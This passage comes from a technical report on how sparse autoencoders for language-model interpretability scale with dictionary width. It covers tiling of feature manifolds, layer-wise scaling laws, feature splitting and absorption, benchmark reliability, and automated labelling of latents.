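These extra latents could have gone to rarer features. Suppose the circle occurs on 10% of tokens and never together with the other features. Going from 8 to 16 latents on the circle reduces the average error over all tokens by 0.0037, or 0.00046 for each added latent. A latent for another feature of the same size would reduce the error more only if that feature occurred more often than about once in 2,200 tokens (own arithmetic). To minimise its error, the SAE should use these latents on the circle rather than on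 any rarer feature of that size.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, generalise this into a model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. The feature ranked i by frequency occurs with probability p_i, proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Giving it n_i latents reduces its loss to n_i^(−β). The SAE then minimises

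Σ p_i n_i^(−β), subject to Σ n_i = N

where N is the total number of latents. At the best allocation, one more latent would save the same amount on any feature. This makes n_i proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

The result depends on whether α or β is larger. If β is larger, the loss from each feature falls quickly as it gets more latents, so assigning further latents to rarer features soon reduces the total loss more. The number of features the SAE finds then grows in proportion to its width. If α is larger, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents at any width, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds 4.5 times as many features (own arithmetic).

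A single frequently occurring manifold can be enough to flatten the returns. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The circle with k = 1 has a β of 2, so it would not take up most of a dictionary in this way. Surfaces with more dimensions are harder to cover. With k = 1, the error on a d-dimensional surface falls roughly as n^(−2/d), so β is below 0.6 once d reaches 4 (own derivation).

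Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial surfaces. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned a positive and a negative direction for each dimension, like the four latents in the k = 2 example. Real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and probably the strongest argument that tiling is not a serious problem.

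Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activated and found that frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. The model assumes a positive α, so these slopes don't support the idea that real SAEs waste latents on tiling. The slopes also may not reflect the true features, because latents need not match them one to one.

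They also looked for tiling in trained dictionaries, since latents that tile the same curve should point in nearly the same direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In the SAE they examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead. A vision model's SAE had many more close pairs, but they could be duplicates.

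This is fairly good evidence against finely tiled circles, because neighboring latents would have a cosine similarity above 0.97 with just 26 latents evenly spaced on a circle (own arithmetic). It is weaker evidence against tiling on surfaces with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can remain far apart. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents this way.

### How the laws change from layer to layer

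The GPT-4 laws come from a single layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted a separate law for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate the exponent and the floor separately. To compare all layers, they therefore fitted a power law without a floor, at k = 50. Three layers in each model had enough widths to fit both the exponent and the floor.

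The benefit of extra width was large in the first layers, fell toward the middle, then rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model before falling again. The exponent at that peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 law gives for k = 50, and the GPT-4 SAEs were trained at the same relative depth. If the benefit varies with depth in a similar way in GPT-4, the published law describes one of the layers where width helps most.

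Differences in the error floor explain much of the variation in the exponent. In the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with enough dictionary widths, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 when the fit had no floor, and from 0.38 to 0.40 when it had one. The error that larger dictionaries could remove fell at nearly the same rate in each layer, but the amount left over differed between layers.

Zaher and colleagues then compared these results with the shape of the activations. Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary around a point, was about 15 to 26 in the six layers with fitted floors, even though each activation has 2,304 or 3,584 numbers. To estimate curvature, they compared how well a flat surface fits an activation's 30 nearest neighbours with how well one fits its 200 nearest. The more the activations bend, the worse the fit becomes over the larger neighbourhood.

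Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in exponents across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. But curvature and the exponents both change gradually with depth, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A flexible curve based only on depth explained 99%.

In a stricter test, Zaher and colleagues left whole blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and then predicted them. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model, while no formula based on depth alone explained more than 18% in either. But once they removed the smooth trend with depth, the shape of the activations could not predict the small differences that remained.

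In real models, curvature and intrinsic dimension are correlated. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each. Among curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error remaining at the largest width, 4,096 latents, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

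The fitted floors in the Gemma models are consistent with this explanation. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. But the comparison covers only three layers per model, and all the evidence from real activations comes from one model family and one collection of SAEs.

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature can leave an error that even an infinitely wide dictionary would not remove, because a few latents can only form a flat approximation to a curved surface. The circle is a counterexample. Even with only one latent active at a time (k = 1), the error approaches zero as latents are added, because each one covers a shorter and therefore flatter arc. In many dimensions, the error falls extremely slowly. Halving the distance between latents that tile a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million times as many latents (own arithmetic), so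 in practice the error would seem to stop falling. In their conclusion, they claim only that width reduces the error slowly over the range they tested, and the evidence supports this weaker claim better.

### More compute or a different architecture?

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about what would help:

| Cause of the flattening | More compute for the same kind of SAE | A different architecture |
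|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Longer training lowers the error of wide dictionaries | Unnecessary |
| Noise | Error falls very slowly, with few new features | A separate dense component could absorb the noise, but would be hard to interpret |
| The SAE's own mistakes | Error falls until only these mistakes and dense content remain | A better encoder helps little, so the dictionary or the sparsity rule may have to change |
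| Tiling of manifolds | Error keeps falling, but most new latents subdivide common features | Dictionary entries with several dimensions could free latents for rarer features |
| Curved activations | Gains vary by layer and are smallest where dimension and curvature are high | Dictionaries that adapt to each region of the activations could follow the curves |

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component, and Zaher and colleagues suggest dictionaries that adapt to each region, but neither group tested its proposal. Longer training is easier to try, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest it would help but not remove the floor.

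Tiling would be the hardest of these problems to notice from reconstruction error. The error could follow a smooth power law however wide the dictionary became, even if most of the new latents only divided up features already in it.

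## Do larger dictionaries yield better features?

Adding latents can reduce reconstruction error whether they represent new concepts or narrower versions of old ones. In the extreme case from Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1, every latent represents a narrower version. The word "Paris" would activate one latent in a travel guide and an unrelated one in a news report, and neither would show what the two activations have in common.

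Nobody trains anything close to that. Gao and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries improve as they widen by evaluating their SAEs in four other ways, mostly on GPT-2 small.

### Four checks beyond reconstruction

Wider dictionaries reduced downstream loss, which measures how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. At a fixed k, this loss closely followed a power law with reconstruction error, so the error that wider dictionaries remove contains information the model uses.

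Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether SAEs find concepts that people would expect. For each task, they trained a small classifier on each latent separately and kept the best result. Wider dictionaries did better. Some of that gain may come from selecting the best result, since 100,000 latents have more chances to fit a task by luck than 2,000 do. Gao and colleagues also call this measure quite noisy.

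The third check tested whether latents have simple explanations. A program called Neuron to Graph took passages that activate a latent, cut each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaced any token that made no difference with a wildcard. The resulting patterns varied a lot in quality. One was right 97% of the time and caught 56% of its latent's activations, while another was right 6% of the time and caught 5%. On average, latents were easiest to explain in wide dictionaries with few active latents. Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to predict how strongly each latent activates, then ran GPT-2 on reconstructions built from those predictions. The same dictionaries did best on this test.

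The last check switched off one latent at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, over 16 positions. If d is the list of changes, V the vocabulary size and T the number of positions, the measure is

spread = (‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂)² / (V × T)

The spread is 100% if every score changes by the same amount and close to 0% if only a few change. Latents had a spread of 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single entries of the raw activation. A latent that changes only a few scores is easier to connect to something the model does.

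| Measure | Wider dictionary | More active latents (higher k) |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Known concepts | Generally better | Better, then worse |
| Token-pattern explanations | Generally better | Worse |
| Narrow effects | Generally better | Better, then worse at k = 512 |

GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 numbers, so an SAE with k = 512 is hardly sparse, and many of its latents are active on a large share of all tokens. At smaller values of k, raising k makes reconstructions more accurate but latents harder to describe. Widening the SAE had no such drawback on these four measures. But checks on a small model may overstate how well the method works, since Gao and colleagues found that many of their latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning.

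### What the 10% result measures

Researchers often report downstream loss as a fraction recovered:

(loss with activation zeroed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activation zeroed − original loss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 2.0. The loss rises to 10.0 when the activations at one layer are set to zero, and to 2.14 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss.

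Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. The figures differ so much because language models improve slowly with compute. If a model's removable loss falls as a power of compute with exponent 0.05, cutting compute by 90% raises it by only about 12% (own arithmetic with an assumed exponent).

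The 10% measures lost performance, not the compute used to train the SAE or the share of GPT-4's features it found. It applies to replacing activations at a single layer. Replacing them at several layers would probably lose more performance, because errors from each layer would carry into the next.

### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested more directly which concepts a dictionary contains. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token and had Sonnet label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically named the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The test may miss some, because it ignores latents outside the top five.

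Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three SAEs, a concept that appeared once in every N tokens, where N is the SAE's number of working latents, had slightly better than even odds of having its own latent. The odds were therefore about even at one appearance per million tokens for the smallest SAE and one per 12 million for the largest.

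They tentatively connect this to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. If a dictionary gave one latent to each of the N most common concepts, its threshold would fall in proportion to 1/N.

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to N as well. Training compute would then grow with N²:

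| Concept appears once in | Working latents needed | Training compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million tokens | 12 million | 1 |
| 100 million tokens | 100 million | about 70 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | about 7,000 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | about 700,000 |

The last column is this report's own calculation. If the data only has to grow as N^0.65, as in Gao and colleagues' convergence tests, the figure in the third row falls to about 1,500, but they expect that trend to break at large widths. Memory is a problem too. For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a dictionary with a billion latents would have about 8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the model itself (also this report's calculation). Dead latents would make the dictionary larger still. At the 65% death rate of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, it would need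 nearly 3 billion latents to have a billion working ones.

An SAE can represent a concept without having a latent specifically for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City. However, a person reading the two labels would have to make the connection, and anyone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find a latent for it.

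Coverage could grow in proportion to width even with severe tiling, where common features take up most of the new latents. Under the model of tiling by Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the rarest feature found would then be proportional to N^−(1+β), which is almost the same as 1/N when β is 0.05 (own derivation).

### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries also split a concept that had one latent into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A San Francisco latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two latents in the medium one and eleven in the largest. The specific latents may each be easy to label, but the general one can disappear. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods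 and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, though the interpreted model may well use that concept.

Widening a dictionary also adds new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Bussmann and colleagues cite an estimate by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in width, a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. On that estimate, if a dictionary grows from 1,000 to 2,000 latents, about 670 would represent new concepts and the other 1,330 would cover what the original 1,000 did, so about two-thirds of the added capacity would go to new concepts (own arithmetic).

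Absorption is harder to notice. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on a small model that writes children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a new latent for that name was active instead. The general latent would probably still have the label "female words", and it would look reliable to anyone who didn't test it on "Lily".

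The sparsity rule encourages the SAE to include general features in more specific latents. With separate latents for "female" and "Lily", the SAE needs both to represent the name. If the direction of the "Lily" latent includes the female part, that latent is enough, and the SAE can activate a different one to represent something else. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents, so they have more opportunities to do this.

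Researchers measure absorption with a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They train a classifier on the raw activations to find the direction that represents, say, "starts with S". They then look for S words on which the SAE's main latents for S contribute too little of that direction and other latents supply the rest. *A is for Absorption* (2024) applied such tests to the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that adjusting width and sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

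### Does performance on tasks rise with width?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of dictionary width. The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. They focused most of their analysis on Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

As the dictionaries widened, downstream loss and auto-interp scores generally improved for every type. Absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAEs described below. Most types also did worse on spurious correlation removal. For this test, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always go together. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If a wide dictionary spreads gender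 over many latents, switching off 20 of them leaves much of the gender information in place. Switching off more latents did not reverse the trend.

The SAEs all trained on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones used more compute but had fewer examples per latent. This could explain some of the decline, since Gao and colleagues' dictionaries of similar widths took up to 7.9 billion tokens to converge, though with far larger batches. But too little training is unlikely to be the main cause of absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE with 20 latents for 40,000 steps on artificial data with 20 known features. The latents for general features still switched off whenever a more specific one was active.

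The result for spurious correlations is less certain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures. Spurious correlation removal failed the audit, as did targeted probe perturbation, a related test that checks whether switching off the latents for one category leaves other categories intact. When the tests switched off 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would have looked better than a trained one. With 10 latents switched off, scores on spurious correlation removal still fell during training for two of four SAEs.

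Chanin also scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents switched off, the probe perturbation score averaged 0.094, but single scores for two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. The auto-interp score was much steadier, averaging 0.839 with a threshold of 0.016. However, Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad labels become a more serious problem as latents get rarer and more specific, so the gain in auto-interp score with width may overstate how well people understand the new latents.

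The audit left out absorption because that score is meant to diagnose one fault, not to measure overall quality. Absorption is still the best evidence that extra width does harm, but that evidence comes only from tests on the first letters of words. Nobody has shown how much dictionaries absorb concepts that matter more to an auditor, such as deception.

Sparse probing, which classifies text using only the few most relevant latents, provides little evidence for either side. Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores varied little across dictionary widths and SAE types. Chanin rates a newer version with 113 datasets as the most reliable measure he tested, though it also did not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design.

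SAE latents can do better than single entries of the raw activation, but SAEs often lose to simpler methods trained on labelled examples. Probing a single entry of the activation gave an accuracy of 0.65 in SAEBench, while Chanin measured 0.72 for a single latent of a public SAE with 65,000 latents. However, none of the Gemma Scope SAEs in *A is for Absorption* matched an ordinary classifier at identifying first letters. Another SAEBench task is to change one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. A supervised method scored 0.87 on this task, while the same public SAE scored 0.71 in Chanin's tests, which may have used slightly different settings.

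Supervised methods have an advantage because the user specifies in advance which concept to look for. Someone who already has a concept and examples of it can use one of these methods and may not need a wider dictionary. The case for SAEs depends more on finding concepts that nobody thought to label, which these benchmarks barely test.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption come from the training objective and that a better objective can largely prevent them. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The version for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full width. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

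loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum is over the five sizes. (A small extra term revives dead latents.) If a general latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" latent comes much later, the general latent must still activate on "Lily", or the reconstructions that don't include the "Lily" latent will be worse.

With an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues compared it with a standard SAE of the same width, trained on the same data:

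| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points is small, since doubling the width from 16,000 to 32,000 latents gained nearly three in Koriagin and colleagues' tests on Llama. Nesting made training take about 50% longer, but the extra time depends on the number of nested sizes, so it should not make wider dictionaries scale any worse if that number stays the same. Nesting also saves some work, because researchers otherwise have to train several separate SAEs to get both general and specific latents.

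As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other types often got worse. Some of that advantage comes from the two tests that Chanin advises against using, but the differences in absorption and splitting do not depend on them. Karvonen and colleagues did not find the same advantage in removing spurious correlations in the smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

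*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Nesting also does not reduce the dictionary size needed to find rare concepts. It adds no latents, and the general latents it preserves take up part of the dictionary.

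## How does automated feature labelling improve with scale?

A dictionary with millions of latents needs millions of labels, far more than people could write. Language models can write them, and when OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, it argued that the labels would improve as the models did. Since then, researchers have tried using stronger models to write the labels, stronger models to score them, more examples, and models trained specifically to write labels. Each change can raise auto-interp scores, but a higher score does not always mean a better label.

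### From passages to a score

Wider dictionaries need more text for labelling as well as for training, because more of their latents are rarely active. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were never active, and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents, only about 10% were active that rarely. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of the larger dictionary's latents were inactive. Even so, if a latent is active once in 10 million tokens, finding the 40 passages that their explainer reads would take about 400 million tokens (own arithmetic).

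After the explainer writes a label, a scorer (also called a simulator) applies it to new passages. Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 random passages that don't. The detection score is the share of passages the scorer correctly classifies as activating the latent or not, so guessing gives about 0.5.

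Different tests can disagree about the same label. One latent's label, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but couldn't predict which part of it would activate the latent. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it described the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the latent was active. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

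Simulation also takes much more compute. For 100 passages, detection uses about 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing about 20,000. Simulation uses 105,000 if the scorer predicts every token at once, which requires probabilities that the providers of the strongest closed models don't release. Predicting one token at a time takes about 500,000. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Scoring can still take most of the budget. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $5 to label 540 latents and $45 to score them.

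### The first results, on neurons

OpenAI's original experiment used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the labels. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them. Using more compute per label can therefore raise scores even when the same model writes the labels.

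OpenAI's experiment varied the sizes of the explainer, the simulator and the interpreted model. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), scores rose slowly as the explainer grew. Larger simulators also did better, though not as well as people. But scores fell steeply as the interpreted model grew. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

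If SAE latents followed the same trend, explainers would have to keep improving just to label larger models equally well. Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern with depth. Latents in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B had the lowest scores, and scores stayed about level after the first few layers. However, the two models they studied have only 8 and 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in much larger ones.

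### Changing one part at a time

The same study separately varied the explainer, the scorer, the number of passages and the dictionary, testing on more than 500 latents. The table gives median scores. Random labels scored 0.51 on both tests.

| What changed | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Explainer: Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
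| Scorer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.72 |
| Passages shown: 10 to 40 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Passages shown: 40 to 60 | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.73 |
| Dictionary: 16,000 to 131,000 latents | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

Labels from an explainer with almost nine times as many parameters had about a fifth less fuzzing error (my calculation). Switching from this larger explainer to Claude made almost no difference, and labels written by a person scored about the same as Claude's. Paulo and colleagues had developed their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts developed for it. Asking the explainer to reason step by step slowed it down without improving the labels.

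Stronger explainers may still produce better labels. On simulation, human labels scored 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's, although this test covered only 100 latents. Fuzzing and detection may be too easy to distinguish good labels from very good ones. Both explainers date from 2024, and far stronger models now exist.

Showing the explainer more passages stopped helping at about 40, but the choice of passages mattered too. Drawing them from the whole range of activation strengths, instead of using only the strongest, raised scores slightly on average, by 0.02 on detection and 0.03 to 0.04 on fuzzing. With only the strongest passages, the explainer tended to write narrow labels. For one latent it wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole range showed that the latent was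 also active on "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting label scored 0.93. For another latent, the wider range made the label worse. The strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89. The label based on the wider range described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Scoring the same labels with a larger scorer raised the scores as much as using a larger explainer did. However, the two tests have identical medians and quartiles for Llama 8B on both measures, which is unlikely for separate experiments, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The simulation results do differ between the two tests, and they also show an effect of the scorer. The same labels scored 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude. Scores from studies with different scorers are therefore not comparable.

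### Training an explainer for the task

The explainers above are general-purpose models following a prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained explainers, without giving them any passages. The explainer's prompt contains a latent's direction in place of a word, along with a question such as what that direction means at a certain layer. The explainer learns to reproduce the label that the standard pipeline wrote for that latent.

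Li and colleagues interpreted Llama-3.1-8B, using about 131,000 latents in each of 31 layers and labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection. They held out 50 latents per layer to test the explainers. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new label matched the existing one, and they used a simulator to measure how well the new label predicted the latent's activations. They fine-tuned this simulator on existing SAE labels, whereas OpenAI had prompted GPT-4. They also had the explainers describe whole activations, which were not in the training data. All scores in the table are out of 100.

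| Explainer | Match with existing labels | Simulation, latents | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the interpreted model itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
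| The existing labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The Llama explainer reached 71% of its final match score, or about 54 points, with only 0.8% of the training set (1,024 latents per layer, about 32,000 in total). The other 99.2% added 22 points, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in data (calculated here from the two end points). With the smaller amount of data, Qwen3-8B scored only about 25 points, lower than the score from copying the label of the nearest latent. With all the data, it came within 6 points of Llama. Training a model on its own latents therefore takes much less labelled data than training a different model on them, but this advantage shrinks as labels become plentiful. On whole activations, the gap between the two models stayed large.

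Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. Much of the advantage has a simpler explanation, which is that a copy of the interpreted model already represents information along the same directions. It can therefore interpret an inserted vector immediately, while another model must learn a translation. Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the interpreted model, has very similar activations and did just as well. Llama-3.1-70B has longer vectors, so it needed a translation matrix. It did worse than Qwen when the matrix started from random values. When Li and colleagues first trained the matrix to align the two models' activations, the 70B model matched the self-explainer in simulation on latents but remained well behind on whole activations.

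General ability can also matter more than similarity to the interpreted model. For Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57 on matching the existing labels, while the interpreted model itself scored 43.

Another of Li and colleagues' tests involves only text, so it can't depend on translating vectors. The explainer saw a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicted how the interpreted model's answer would change without the hint. Llama-3.1-8B got 64% of these predictions exactly right for itself, while Qwen3-8B got 57% right for Llama, even though it got 83% right for itself. But a fine-tuned copy of a model can still answer questions much as the original does, so it may succeed by answering the question again rather than by observing its own internals.

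The match scores probably understate how good the labels are. Li and colleagues inspected 100 outputs that GPT-4.1-mini had rated zero and blamed the explainer alone for only about 27% of them. The existing label was poor in 43.5% of cases. For example, one latent was active on phrases such as "rather than". The existing label described these as technical terms about computation, while the trained explainer correctly wrote that the latent indicated comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues did not check the highly rated outputs in the same way, and an explainer that had learned to repeat a bad label would get the top score there.

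### Labels that are too broad

During OpenAI's neuron project, Leo Gao noticed that many labels were too broad. His example was a neuron that activates on "don't stop". A label covering every "stop" correctly predicts that the neuron will activate on the strongly activating passages, which all contain the word, and that it will stay inactive on nearly all random passages. The label is wrong only on passages that use "stop" in other ways, such as "bus stop" or "full stop", and a random sample rarely includes one. The label has high recall because it covers the neuron's activations, but low precision because most of the text it describes does not activate the neuron.

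The following calculation shows why this gets worse as latents become rarer, as Gao and colleagues warn. Suppose a label describes every passage that activates a latent, plus nine times as many that don't, so that its precision is 10%. Suppose also that the scorer applies the label perfectly to equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages:

| Passages that activate the latent | Passages the label describes | Precision | Detection score (own arithmetic) |
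|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.955 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.9995 |

The score for an equally imprecise label approaches 1 as the latent gets rarer. Splitting makes this worse, because a label can stay the same while the latent narrows. If the eleven San Francisco latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were each active on a different eleventh of the mentions, and all were labelled "San Francisco", each label would have a precision of about 9% but still get a nearly perfect detection score.

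Measuring precision directly takes far more compute. For the rarest latent in the table, finding 100 passages that fit the label would mean checking about 100,000 random ones. At the usual passage length, that is 17 million tokens for one latent, a thousand times as many as for scoring 100 passages (own arithmetic). Gao and colleagues therefore measured precision with Neuron to Graph's token patterns, which take little compute to check but can't express most of what a sentence can.

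Harder test passages would solve this with fewer resources. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate latents with similar directions, so that a label for "don't stop" would have to exclude passages that activate a latent for "bus stop". They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between similar latents. *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper on vision models, similarly criticises human evaluations as unreliable because they usually show people only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly.

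*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to OpenAI's labels. A neuron had to be active on all text that referred to the concept in its label and on no other text. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts. An explainer trained on such labels, as in Li and colleagues' method, could also learn to write broad labels.

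### Better labels, better scorers or easier features?

An increase in the average score can come from any of these. OpenAI's neuron project gives an extreme example of easier features. The researchers adjusted directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL until GPT-4's labels predicted their activations well. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score rose from 0.147 for that layer's neurons to 0.718 for the new directions, although neither the explainer nor the scorer had improved. Some increase was inevitable because the method selected directions for their scores, but the increase was far larger than any gain from a stronger explainer in the tests described here.

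SAEs also raise the score, though they aren't optimised for it. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing, even counting only the 32 most active for each token, while latents from the 131,000-latent dictionary scored 0.76. An SAE with random weights scored 0.55, so an explainer can't produce good scores for features with no clear meaning. Much of the progress since 2023 has probably come from better features to label.

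Widening the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents produced a smaller gain, raising detection from 0.70 to 0.74, and this gain is harder to interpret. The new latents may have clearer meanings, but rarer latents are also easier to distinguish from random text, as the calculation above shows. Scoring both dictionaries on passages from similar latents would help separate the two explanations. If the gain disappeared, it probably came from the choice of test passages.

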